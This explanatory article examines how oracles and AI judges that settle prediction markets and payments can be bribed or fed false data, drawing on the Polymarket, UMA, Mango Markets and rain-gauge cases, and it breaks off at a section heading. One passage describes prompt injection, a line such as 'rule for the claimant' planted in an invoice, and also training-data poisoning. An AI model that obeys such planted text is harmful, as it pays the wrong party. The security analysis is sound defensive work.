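# Economic security of AI judges that control money or resources

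## What is an AI judge that controls money, and when is it economically secure?

An AI judge is an AI system, usually a large language model, whose ruling decides who receives money or some other resource and triggers the transfer without a person's approval. A model that only advises a manager, for example by summarising a dispute, is not a judge in this sense.

An AI judge is one kind of oracle, which in cryptocurrency means any mechanism that gives a contract or program the information about the world that it needs to pay out. A blockchain, for example, is a shared public ledger on which programs can hold and send money. These programs can check a balance or a date, but they can't find out on their own who won an election, so an outside source has to supply such facts. The source may be a feed of market prices, a committee, a vote, or a language model that reads the news. Settlement is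 the step that then fixes the contract's outcome and pays the money.

Anyone who stands to gain from a false answer has a reason to bribe or trick the oracle. An oracle is economically secure when no attack, on one ruling or on several together, gains more than it costs. Most of the evidence on this comes from prediction markets and crypto finance, where payouts are large and records are public. Only some of it applies to a chatbot that grants refunds, mostly because a refund has no market price and no pool of traders.

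### Where AI systems decide payments today

Prediction markets, where people trade claims on elections, sports results or court decisions, are the clearest cases. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how these markets settle, reports that their daily volume has at times passed $1 billion. Polymarket, one of the largest platforms, uses two oracles to settle bets. A price feed from the company Chainlink automatically settles bets on whether an asset will go up or down. Everything else goes to UMA, a system in which anyone may propose an outcome and anyone may dispute it within two hours. If a second proposal is also disputed, holders of UMA's token vote. No language model decides the outcome at any stage, although UMA has run a language model agent alongside its human proposers. The agent gathers evidence and suggests outcomes but has no capital at risk.

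Delphi, which the AI infrastructure company Gensyn launched in April 2026, has a working AI judge. Whoever creates a market picks the model that will settle it, and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can't change afterwards, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). The creator also writes the settlement prompt, starting from a template. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that creators can choose a fast model from a curated list or a slower option that runs an open-source model in an environment where anyone can repeat the computation and compare the answer.

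Kalshi, a US exchange and Polymarket's main rival, has its staff decide outcomes and uses an AI agent to check their decisions. One employee enters an outcome and a second determines it independently. Harrison, an internal agent that Kalshi built on Anthropic's Claude model, then checks whether both answers match its own suggested answer, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*.

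An AI agent can also control money by holding a wallet, an account from which it can spend. Delphi's contracts work the same way for human and software traders, so an agent can buy, sell and redeem shares there directly, and one model may settle a market that other models priced. Such an agent is a judge of its own payments, since every purchase or transfer is a decision that someone else may want to influence.

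More ordinary systems fit the definition too. A model that reviews advertisements decides who gets access to an audience, and a model that handles refunds or insurance claims decides who gets cash. Each is an AI judge to the extent that its approval takes effect without an employee confirming it, and it is often hard for outsiders to tell whether an employee does.

The AI Arbitrator, a private arbitration service, is not an AI judge in the strict sense, despite its name. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the model summarises the submissions, analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then revises and issues. The parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell how much of the final award came from the model. The service opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone, as the association's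 *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced. As of March 2026 it had not issued its first award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). By December 2026 it also covered commercial cases, but was still limited to two-party, documents-only disputes in which both sides opt in.

### What a false ruling is worth

Prediction markets mostly trade binary contracts, which have two possible outcomes and pay $1 or nothing. On Polymarket, each dollar of collateral creates one Yes share and one No share, and only the winning share pays out after settlement. Until then, both trade between zero and $1, and a Yes price of 65 cents means that traders put the chance of Yes at about 65%. Once everybody knows the result, losing shares trade near zero.

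Liu and colleagues describe the attack this makes possible. Suppose the true answer is Yes, and shares in No cost 1 cent each. An attacker buys 500,000 No shares for $5,000, forces a ruling of No and redeems the shares for $500,000. The attacker gains $495,000, minus the cost of forcing the ruling. That money comes from the holders of Yes shares, who were right but get nothing.

In practice the attacker would pay more than $5,000. Polymarket matches buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers, and a large buyer takes the cheapest offers first and then moves to more expensive ones. If only 100,000 shares are on sale at 1 cent, the next 200,000 at 3 cents and the last 200,000 at 10 cents, the same purchase costs $27,000 and the gain drops to $473,000. Delphi instead uses a formula that raises the price of a side as people buy it. On both platforms, a shortage of cheap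 shares limits the attacker, sometimes more than any security measure does.

An oracle's designers can't know in advance how many shares an attacker will be able to buy, or at what price, so they use open interest, the total value of positions awaiting settlement. If 500,000 pairs of shares exist, $500,000 of collateral backs them, and no ruling can pay out more than that. An attacker would gain the full amount only by getting every losing share for free, so open interest is a safe upper bound on what an attacker can gain from the market itself. Liu and colleagues use it this way, measuring each market's open interest when someone challenged the proposed outcome.

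The bound can be too low. Trading on Polymarket continues until settlement, and each new dollar of collateral creates another pair of shares, so open interest can grow after someone has measured it, partly through the attacker's own buying. The bound also leaves out side bets. If a second platform copies the first one's ruling, an attacker with positions on both can earn more than the first market holds.

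### Comparing the gain with the cost

The manipulation gain, written π, is the most an attacker can earn from one false ruling. In the example it is $495,000. The cost of corruption, C, is everything the attacker must spend or expect to lose to obtain that ruling, such as bribes, faked evidence, computing time and forfeited deposits. The price of the shares has already come off the gain, so it doesn't count again in C. For a single ruling, economic security requires

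C ≥ π

If the false ruling costs $200,000 to obtain, the attacker makes a profit of $295,000. If it costs $600,000, the attacker loses $105,000 and so has no financial reason to try.

A judge can pass this test in each market separately and still be worth attacking. If $300,000 buys lasting control of a judge that settles ten markets, and an attacker can gain $50,000 by manipulating each one, then no single market justifies the attack, but all ten together yield $500,000. The full formal bound has to cover such combinations, including cases where the same deposit protects several markets.

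An attack can be worth attempting even if it will probably fail. An attacker who holds the $5,000 of shares and has a one-in-ten chance of changing the ruling would collect $50,000 on average, or $45,000 after paying for the shares. The attack is profitable on average if attempting it costs less than $45,000.

The same comparison applies outside markets, but its inputs are harder to find. A refund system, for example, has no open interest. The nearest substitute is the most it can pay out in total before a person steps in, because an attacker who finds a message that works can send it again from another account.

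### Why an accurate judge can still be insecure

A judge can be right 99% of the time on a test set even if anyone can buy its verdict for $100. If that judge controlled the market above, an attacker could pay $100 and come away with $494,900. The 99% was measured on questions where nobody interfered, but an attacker chooses which question to interfere with, and will choose one with a lot of money on it.

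A coin flip that nobody can influence satisfies the condition for any sum, because no amount of spending changes how the coin lands. But it is wrong half the time. If traders knew that a coin would settle the market, they would price both sides near 50 cents whatever had happened in the world, so nobody would learn anything from the price.

A usable judge needs both properties, and each calls for different work. Liu and colleagues therefore separate benign errors from manipulation. Benign errors are common in their data, where more than half of the observed challenges arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early. A payout can also look wrong when nobody has cheated and the oracle has followed its rules. In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would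 end, which was settled using a federal agency's website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency updated its site on the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

Hall argues that a model doesn't have to be perfect as long as it is predictable, because traders can price in its known quirks. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but it doesn't help against a bribe, because the attacker knows about the bribe and the other traders don't.

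### The four points of attack

An attacker can corrupt an oracle through its data, its voters, the model's input or the operator who runs the model. Not every oracle has all four, but the cost of corruption is never higher than the cost of corrupting the cheapest one it has. Spending heavily to protect one therefore adds little security if another stays cheap to corrupt.

The data are the records the judge consults to find out what happened. Hall describes a contract on territorial control in Ukraine that relied on a single online map, which someone allegedly edited to influence the outcome. A careful human reading the same map would also have been misled.

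Where people vote on the outcome, security depends on the voters. Even if thousands of token holders can vote, an attacker may need to win over only a few of them, or may already be one of those few. On UMA, the ten largest wallets hold more than half of the voting power in most disputes, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026).

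The model's input is everything the language model reads before it rules, including its instructions, web pages and the parties' own submissions. The characteristic attack on this input is prompt injection, text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. Unlike false data, this text doesn't have to be believable. A human who saw "rule for the claimant" at the foot of an invoice would ignore it or grow suspicious, but a model may comply. Hall also mentions a slower attack, planting material in the model's training data long before the contract exists, but considers it costly and uncertain.

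Operators choose the model, run it and report its answer. Kalshi has no outside voters to corrupt, but that concentrates power in the company. In a complaint quoted in DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, the Massachusetts Attorney General objects that Kalshi "writes the rules for the contract, determines the basis for settlement". Delphi distributes the operator's role but doesn't remove it. A market's creator writes the prompt that settles it and, according to Gensyn, also keeps a position in that market. Repeating the computation can confirm that a given model gave a given answer to a given prompt, but not that the prompt was fair.

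Much of the case for AI judges rests on credible neutrality, meaning that a ruling does not depend on who has money on which side. Hall argues that a language model owns no tokens and can't take a bribe. That is true of the model, and replacing a token vote with one removes the voters as a target. But an attacker can still target the data or the input, or bribe the operator.

### Stakes, bonds and slashing

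Designers raise the cost of corruption mainly by requiring deposits that people can lose. A stake is a deposit that a voter or operator can lose for misconduct, and slashing is the penalty that takes it away. A bond is a deposit that someone posts with a single claim or challenge and loses if that claim or challenge proves wrong.

On Polymarket, the bond for proposing an outcome is typically $750, which is enough to discourage carelessness but small next to the attacker's potential profit of $495,000. An attacker who proposes the false outcome and gets caught loses the bond and the $5,000 of shares, $5,750 in all. The attack breaks even if the false proposal has a little over a 1% chance of being accepted, so the protection comes almost entirely from people who watch for false proposals and dispute them.

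Once a dispute reaches a vote, security depends on the stake behind the vote and the corruption threshold, α, which is the share of voting weight an attacker needs to control the outcome. For UMA that share is 65%. Liu and colleagues compared the stake needed to control the vote with the open interest in 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets. Open interest was larger in 24 of them, even with all the available stake counted. In the other 3,005, the stake was large enough to deter an attack, provided that a cheating majority would lose it. UMA doesn't guarantee that loss, because the winning vote defines the correct answer and nobody independent reviews it afterwards. UMA relies partly on the expectation that its token would fall in value if the oracle were corrupted, but that loss has no fixed relation to the attacker's gain.

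## How have people profited by feeding automated judges false data?

Most known cases of people corrupting a judge's data were discovered through a confession or an odd coincidence, so nobody knows how many other attempts have succeeded. The best-measured case is a Polymarket contract on the price of Bitcoin. Its trades are public, so researchers could estimate how often people tried to corrupt its data, how often they succeeded and what they earned.

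### A bet on the next five minutes

On 12 February 2026 Polymarket began offering a bet on whether Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night. Up shares win if Bitcoin's price when the contract closes is at or above its price when the contract opened (the strike), and Down shares win if it is below.

Until August 2026 the contract took both prices from single readings of Chainlink's feed. Several data firms each calculate an average price across the many exchanges they cover, giving larger trades more weight. Independent operators each take the median of those averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' figures. This makes it hard to get Chainlink to publish a price that no exchange has, but a large enough order can still change the price on the exchanges themselves. Covering many exchanges helps less than it seems to,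 because traders who profit from price gaps keep the exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of each other, so a price change on the largest one soon spreads to the rest.

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Binance's price is a good but imperfect stand-in for the Chainlink feed. It is typically about 0.025% away from Chainlink's price and finishes on the same side of the strike as the official outcome in about 85% of five-minute cycles.

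A tiny price change can be worth a lot because the contract pays all or nothing. A 0.01% rise in Bitcoin earns $2 for someone who owns $20,000 of it, but if that rise carries the price from just below the strike to just above it, someone who owns 20,000 Up shares collects $20,000. The strike is usually close to the market price. In half of all cycles, Bitcoin moved less than 0.066% between the open and the close.

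The cost of corruption is what the manipulator loses by buying Bitcoin high and selling it low, plus trading fees. The manipulator has to move the Bitcoin price only for the last few seconds of a cycle and can sell the Bitcoin afterwards. Comparing trading volumes therefore makes the attack look more expensive than it is. In the median cycle, about 105,000 shares changed hands on Polymarket, against $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, so the market to move was thirty times the size of the prize.

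Suppose a trader holds 20,000 shares of the slightly less likely side, which pay $20,000 if that side wins. Dai and colleagues found that in close contests, that side won 41% of the time in normal cycles and 65% of the time when a large late order favoured it. If placing such an order raises the chance of winning by the same 24 percentage points, it adds $4,800 to the expected payout, and the trader profits as long as buying and reselling the Bitcoin costs less than that. On a $1 million purchase, the trader could lose almost half a percent, about seven times the typical price move over a whole cycle, and still come out ahead.

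### What changed when the contract launched

The launch created a natural experiment because no five-minute contract existed before it. Dai and colleagues compared the contract's first 56 days with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any Bitcoin contracts that settle on Chainlink's feed. They divided every five minutes of Binance trading into thirty ten-second slices and measured the order flow in each, which is the dollars traders spent on immediate purchases minus the dollars they received from immediate sales.

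Before the launch, the last ten seconds of each cycle looked like most other ten-second intervals. Afterwards, order flow in those seconds was about 50% higher relative to the rest of the cycle, and price moves were 15% larger. About a tenth of the final move then reversed within the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch. The reversal helps to distinguish traders pushing the price from traders reacting to news, because if people had bought on news about Bitcoin's value, the price would have stayed up.

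The launch date alone is weak evidence, because the Bitcoin market may have changed in other ways over those months. Comparing cycles within the same 56 days gives stronger evidence. In about 6% of them, an Up share still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, so a small change in Bitcoin's price could decide the result. The late jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in these cycles as in the others, and about a quarter of the price move reversed.

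As a close contest neared settlement, market makers, the professional traders who post prices at which they will buy and sell, offered about 64% less on Polymarket near the current price than in other cycles, but about 19% more on Binance. This is consistent with manipulation, because a maker who sells to a manipulator on Polymarket ends up with the losing side. Manipulators are less of a threat to makers on Binance, who mostly fear customers who know where Bitcoin is going, since a manipulator doesn't have that knowledge.

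### Near-certain outcomes that flipped

To find the cycles most likely to contain a push, Dai and colleagues divided the order flow in the last ten seconds by the median flow in the earlier slices of the same cycle. The typical ratio is about 0.9. They labelled the top tenth as manipulated, which was 1,613 of 16,073 cycles, all with a ratio of 16 or more. This cut-off is a convention, so the group probably includes some innocent large orders and misses some smaller pushes. But the researchers didn't select cycles based on who won, because the measure doesn't use the contract's price or outcome.

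These cycles were disproportionately common in quiet hours, when an order of the same size moves the price further. About 44% were at weekends, compared with 27% of normal cycles. Trading was also light until the end of the cycle, with order flow of $18,000 in a typical earlier slice, compared with $43,000 in normal cycles.

When traders gave one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close, that side lost only 1% of normal cycles. It lost 34% of the 304 cycles in which a large late order went against it, or about 104 losses in 56 days, almost two a day. A trader who could arrange such an order and paid 10 cents a share for the unlikely side would get back an average of $3.40 for every dollar spent on shares.

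These win rates don't show motive, because a large purchase in the last seconds raises the price and makes its side more likely to win even if the buyer has never heard of Polymarket. The case for intent has to rest on the timing of the late orders, which began when the contract launched and were heaviest in the cycles where they could decide the result.

### Could the late orders have been hedges?

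Market makers have an innocent reason to trade Bitcoin while the contract is open. A maker who has sold many Up shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin, which is called hedging. If enough makers did this at once, their purchases might push the price above the strike without anyone planning it.

Dai and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. A hedge is useful only while the value of the shares responds to Bitcoin's price. It responds strongly near the strike, but when one side costs 95 cents with ten seconds left, an ordinary move in Bitcoin hardly changes it, so the maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet late orders overturned these contracts a third of the time.

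The timing also doesn't fit hedging. Market makers built up their exposure steadily over the cycle, to about 1,350 shares by the start of the last ten seconds, so hedging purchases should have built up steadily too. Instead, net buying on Binance was still close to zero 215 seconds into the 300-second cycle, then jumped at the very end.

The timing argument is weaker, because a maker might delay hedging to save on trading costs. The stronger argument is that a maker has little reason to hedge a position that carries almost no risk. Some of the late orders in close contests may still be hedges, and Dai and colleagues conclude only that hedging can't account for the whole pattern.

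### Who made the money

Since every Polymarket trade is on a public blockchain, the researchers could work out what each wallet earned in each cycle. They called a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated cycles and made a total of at least $2,000 in them. Of roughly 243,000 wallets, 821 met both criteria. Together they made $8.2 million in the manipulated cycles, or about $5,100 per cycle, and roughly broke even in the rest. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the manipulated cycles and everyone else lost $7.6 million. All these figures are before fees.

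This method identifies people who won on Polymarket but can't show whether they placed the late orders on Binance, because Binance's trade records give the price, size and direction of each trade but not the trader's name. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a wallet could also pass their test through luck or unrelated information.

The 821 wallets broke even in normal cycles, but this is only weak evidence that they were manipulators. The luckiest traders from one set of cycles would probably do no better than average in another, whether or not they had manipulated anything. The sorting also inflates the remaining traders' losses, because it removes many of the winners from that group. So the $8.2 million is a rough estimate of what manipulators took. It probably includes some lucky traders' profits, and it leaves out any manipulator who made less than $2,000.

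### Why fifteen minutes is safer than five

Dai and colleagues also modeled the attack mathematically. In their model, people buy or sell Bitcoin one at a time. Some know whether Bitcoin is worth more or less than its current price, and the rest trade at random. A manipulator who already holds Up shares can buy Bitcoin once just before the close. That purchase changes the outcome only if earlier purchases and sales have nearly cancelled out, leaving the price near the strike.

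The longer the contract runs, the less likely this becomes, because the informed traders all push the price in the same direction. Take an even number of earlier trades, n, and let q be the share that comes from informed traders. The chance that purchases and sales cancel exactly is

n! / ((n/2)!)² × ((1 − q²)/4)^(n/2)

If 30% of trades are informed, this is about 46% after two trades and 7% after twenty. A manipulator with a fixed budget therefore has fewer and fewer chances to decide the result.

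In the model, the possibility of manipulation also hurts traders in cycles where nobody manipulates the price. Once someone has bought Up shares, the Bitcoin market maker suspects that any late Bitcoin purchase may be an attempt to push the price up, so it raises the price less in response. A genuine late recovery then sometimes fails to lift the price back over the strike. In one worked example, an Up share that costs 50 cents wins only 47% of the time.

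Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract helps test whether a contract's length affects attempts to push the price. It started in October 2025, four months before the five-minute contract, and used the same feed in the same way. During those months it was Polymarket's most heavily traded short-term crypto contract, so a lack of such attempts can't be explained by too little money at stake.

The fifteen-minute contract settles on the quarter hour, when automated trading programs may be active anyway. To account for this, Dai and colleagues measured how much late order flow on the quarter hour exceeded the flow at other five-minute marks, then subtracted the same difference for the period before the contract existed. This left an increase of 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. They found no detectable effect on the size of price moves and no reversal afterwards.

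Traders can still push the price during a longer contract, since a large enough order always moves it. A fifteen-minute contract might be worth attacking if it had much more money in it.

### Settling on an average

The researchers posted the first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported it on 15 July. Two weeks later Polymarket announced it would stop using single price readings. The five-minute contract's strike and closing prices were each averaged over 30 seconds from 7 August, and over 60 seconds from 14 August.

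Suppose a push lifts Bitcoin by $60 for the last ten seconds. With a single reading at the close, the settlement price rises by the full $60. With a 60-second average, only ten of the sixty seconds are too high, so the settlement price rises by

$60 × 10/60 = $10

The same push has a sixth of its former effect. To raise the average by $60, the manipulator would have to lift the price by $360 for ten seconds or keep it $60 too high for the whole minute. Either would take much more buying, and holding it there for a full minute would give other traders time to sell at the inflated price.

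Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second average. Late order flow fell from 30% to 13% above its pre-launch level and was no longer heavier in close contests. The size of late price moves returned to normal. Large late orders still appeared in about 6% of cycles, but they no longer helped the side they favoured. The table gives the percentage of cycles in which the less likely side won, first with single readings (February to April) and then with the average (August to October).

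| Market's confidence in the favourite | Single reading: normal cycles | Single reading: large late order against the favourite | 60-second average: normal cycles | 60-second average: large late order against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% | 2% | 2.5% |

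The market's confidence is its price 10 seconds before the close in the earlier period. In the later period, it is the price 60 seconds before the close, when the averaging begins.

Profits fell as well. Dai and colleagues reapplied their profit test to the 79 days before the change, and the 921 wallets that passed had gained $7.4 million in manipulated cycles. In the 79 days of averaging, only 323 of those wallets were still trading the contract, and they made $8,000 in manipulated cycles, or about $6 per cycle.

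Part of that drop would have happened under any rule, because traders chosen for their past profits usually do worse later, and the bad publicity may have driven some away. The win rates in the table are better evidence for the remedy because they don't depend on picking out past winners. The researchers also found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their orders over the whole minute.

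Averaging works for a quantity that anyone can measure continuously, but not for an election result or the date of a ceasefire. The nearest equivalent for a judge that reads web pages would be to check a page several times over a day or two, so that a brief false edit wouldn't be enough to change the ruling.

### Borrowing against an inflated token

An attacker can also profit by manipulating an asset's price and then borrowing against the asset. Mango Markets was a crypto platform whose programs lent money against customers' assets, valuing them at market prices. In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two accounts and used one to sell the other a large position in contracts that tracked the price of MNGO, the platform's own thinly traded token. He then bought enough MNGO on outside exchanges to raise its price more than tenfold in under an hour.

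On paper, the account that had bought the contracts now held an enormous profit. The platform accepted that profit as collateral and let Eisenberg borrow about $110 million of other customers' crypto, which prosecutors say he never meant to repay. The price then collapsed, and so did the value of the collateral. According to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, Eisenberg returned $67 million, which left him about $43 million before his own costs.

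Eisenberg described this as a successful and legal trading strategy, but in April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. The government still had to decide whether to retry him on the commodities charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

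The wire fraud ruling depended on whether Eisenberg had lied. Subramanian found that he hadn't, because the platform itself measured the value of his collateral. He also found that Eisenberg hadn't broken a promise to repay, because Mango had no terms of service and nothing at trial showed that its "borrow" function created a duty to repay.

Prosecutors appealed the acquittal, arguing in a brief of 22 December 2025 that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*). They also compare Mango's program to the software banks use to approve loans, and point out that people controlled Mango's program and could pause it.

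The comparison with bank software matters because many AI judges will also take their facts from outside sources without asking the parties to vouch for anything. If Subramanian's reasoning holds, someone who distorts those facts through real trades may not have made a false statement to anyone. Prosecutors would then need a different charge, such as market manipulation, and there may be no equivalent charge when the judge is deciding a refund or a grant.

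### A map and a thermometer

Mango's attacker needed millions of dollars to start with, but someone who already has access to a web page can change it for free. The edited Ukraine map that Hall describes belonged to the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. In November 2025, Polymarket was using the map to settle a contract on whether Russia would take the town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. Around the deadline, the map briefly showed a Russian advance. The institute later acknowledged that someone had made an unapproved edit, which confirms that the data was false but doesn't prove that whoever made the edit had bet on the outcome.

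Physical instruments have the same weakness. In April 2026, suspicion arose that someone had tampered with a temperature sensor at a Paris airport to win bets on the weather. Bets on a day's highest temperature are especially easy to corrupt because a single false spike can set the maximum. If a sensor reads five degrees too high for ten minutes, the day's maximum can rise by up to five degrees, while the 24-hour average rises by less than 0.04.

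France's gambling regulator later ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, as Mamudi reported in *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (2026). The order was against the platform and doesn't establish who, if anyone, tampered with the sensor.

### Rain gauges and song royalties

This kind of fraud is also possible outside prediction markets and crypto. The US government backs an insurance policy for pasture that pays out when rainfall in an area drops below its historical average. Weather stations supply the figures, and a rancher doesn't have to show that any grass has died. This saves the cost of sending inspectors to every ranch, but who gets paid then depends on a few unguarded gauges.

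Two ranchers from south-eastern Colorado exploited rainfall insurance in 2016 and 2017. According to federal prosecutors, people in the scheme covered rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas or cut their wires so that they recorded too little rain. The two men pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $6.6 million in restitution and civil settlements. The tools can't have cost more than a few dollars. Because the policy pays by area, a falsely dry reading could also trigger payments to neighbours who knew nothing about the scheme, so the insurer's loss may have exceeded the attackers' gain.

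YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with a library of registered recordings and can send the advertising revenue from a matching video to whoever registered the recording. Two men in Arizona used false paperwork and an approved intermediary to register more than 50,000 songs they didn't own. They collected more than $23 million in royalties between 2017 and 2021 and later pleaded guilty. A court sentenced one of them to 70 months in prison in 2023.

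Content ID may have identified every one of those songs correctly, but the matching software had no way to check who owned them. The scheme made millions because the same false claim of ownership worked thousands of times. The average song brought in less than $460, too little for most owners to notice or pursue, so a limit on each payment would hardly have slowed the scheme.

In all of these cases, a source that was cheap to corrupt determined a much larger payment, and no independent source checked it. Even Chainlink's feed, which drew on many exchanges, depended on one price at one instant. Extra sources make an attack more expensive only if the attacker has to corrupt each of them separately. If ten news sites copy the same false map, a language model that reads all ten would be as wrong as one that reads a single site.

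## What happens when the people who vote on an outcome have money on it?

When Polymarket's traders can't agree on what happened, UMA's token holders vote on the outcome. This may help protect against a single false source, because each voter can check the evidence separately. But the voters are anonymous, and nothing stops them from betting on the outcomes they decide. Each token also counts as one vote, so a wealthy trader can buy more influence.

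### How UMA settles a dispute

After an event, someone proposes an outcome to UMA and posts the $750 bond. UMA originally let anyone do this, but in August 2025 it adopted an oracle update that limits Polymarket proposals to approved addresses, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). UMA says that to join the default list, an address needs at least five Polymarket proposals in the previous six months and an accuracy above 95%.

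Anyone can still dispute a proposal by posting another $750 bond. If someone also disputes the second proposal, token holders debate the question for 24 to 48 hours on the chat service Discord before they vote, according to Polymarket's *Resolution*. The winner of the dispute gets their bond back plus half of the loser's, or $375.

Holders must stake their tokens before they can vote. For 24 hours they submit hashes, scrambled codes that commit them to an answer without showing it. Over the next 24 hours they reveal their answers, and UMA's program checks each one against its hash. For a result to be valid, UMA's *DVM 2.0* requires at least 5 million tokens to vote and at least 65% of all staked tokens to back the same answer. If either condition fails, the vote moves to another round. After four failures, voters can delete the question.

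Anyone who backs the losing answer, or misses the vote, loses 0.1% of their stake to the voters who backed the winner. A million UMA tokens were worth about $510,000 in May 2026, so a wrong vote would have cost their owner $510. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) quotes Polymarket as saying that these penalties create "strong financial disincentives" whatever bets a voter holds. It is hard to believe that a $510 penalty would deter a voter who has bet $50,000 on the result.

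### Is control of the vote too expensive to buy?

UMA's main defence is the price of its token. According to UMA's *FAQs*, an attacker would need 65% of all UMA tokens, which would cost far more than the attacker could earn from any false ruling. All UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million in May 2026, so 65% of them would have cost about $30 million, or more once the attacker's buying had raised the price.

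But the voting rule counts only staked tokens. Suppose holders have staked 20 million, roughly the number that voted in one contested market in March 2025. Someone who controlled 13 million of those, worth $6.6 million at 51 cents each, would decide the outcome. An attacker who had to buy unstaked tokens and stake them would need about 37 million, worth $19 million, because the new stake also raises the total.

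The cost of corruption is the value the attacker's tokens lose after the attack, not their full purchase price, because the attacker still owns them. UMA expects its token's price to collapse after a corrupt ruling, and a one-week lock-up is meant to stop voters from selling before it does. An attacker who bought $19 million of tokens would lose about $15 million if the price fell by 80%, but only $1.9 million if it fell by 10%.

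How far the price falls depends partly on whether UMA's customers leave. Polymarket stayed after the most notorious ruling, on the minerals market described below. A year later, in March 2026, UMA held 354 votes on Polymarket disputes, more than three times as many as in March 2025.

The token's value also has to keep pace with the bets it protects. By May 2026 it had fallen 98% from its 2021 peak, while disputes over large markets had become more common. When the token's price halves, the cost of buying control also halves, even if the voters are just as honest.

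UMA's designers foresaw this. UMA's *Known Issues* describes a plan to charge contracts fees and use the money to buy and destroy tokens, which would make votes more expensive to corrupt. Setting the right fee requires knowing how much money depends on UMA's answers, but anyone can write an unregistered contract that copies a ruling. The possible profit from corrupting a vote is then larger than UMA's calculation shows.

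Staked votes can protect most challenged markets if cheating voters lose their stake, according to a simulation by Liu and colleagues that used past Polymarket and UMA data. The danger is greatest in the largest markets and in any market where an attacker can get votes without buying tokens.

### The minerals deal

In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract, with about $7 million in trading volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed settling it as Yes, although no qualifying agreement existed. Others challenged the proposal, but token holders voted to settle it as Yes.

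In *When the Oracle Is the Attack*, an article on a blockchain software company's website, Antoine (2026) blames a holder known as BornTooLate.eth, who allegedly spent weeks accumulating tokens and then cast 5 million votes through three accounts, about 25% of all votes in the dispute. Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented".

Retellings have exaggerated the numbers. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* puts the holder's share at more than 25% of UMA's tokens, but the holder's 5 million tokens were closer to 6% of the supply. Antoine writes that the correct side lost $7 million, but that figure is the trading volume, which counts a share again every time someone resells it.

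A quarter of the votes couldn't have decided the result alone, because an answer needed more than half. Other holders must have supplied at least as many votes for Yes. They may have had bets too, misread the evidence, or expected Yes to win and voted for it to avoid the penalty. It is well established that the result was false, but not how much BornTooLate.eth's votes contributed to it.

About six weeks later, on 8 May 2025, UMA raised the required majority to 65%. It explained that the old rule could settle a dispute even when voters were divided, but didn't mention the minerals market. Under the new rule, a bloc with 25% of the stake needs another 40% from other voters. But any bloc with more than 35% can now prevent an answer from winning.

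### Was it a suit?

In a much larger market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. After news outlets published pictures of him in formal clothes, the oracle's initial answer was Yes. Token holders overturned it, arguing that an earlier ruling had found that a similar outfit was not a suit. Gensyn puts the trading volume at over $240 million.

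Critics accuse UMA's large holders of using vague wording to protect their own bets. The voters said they were following precedent. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, had defended an earlier vote in similar terms in 2024, in a market on whether Donald Trump's son Barron was involved in launching a crypto token. He told DL News that the question was ambiguous and that voters had chosen "the least bad answer in a difficult situation".

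Lists of UMA's failures often include both the minerals and suit rulings, but only the minerals ruling was clearly false. Honest voters who read the news in March 2025 would have agreed that Ukraine had not made a deal, but they could have looked at the same photograph of Zelensky and disagreed about whether he was wearing a suit. An unpopular answer to the suit question doesn't show that anyone cheated. Better evidence of cheating would be a voter who read the word "suit" one way in an earlier market and the opposite way after placing a bet.

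Ambiguity makes cheating safer because a self-interested vote looks like an honest one. Other holders then have little reason to sell their tokens, so the fall in price that is supposed to deter the attack may never happen. These disputes can involve very large sums. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a market on peace with Iran stalled in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent". Gensyn argues that such cases need more precise contract wording, since a better voting system can't supply a definition that the contract lacks.

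### How many voters had bets?

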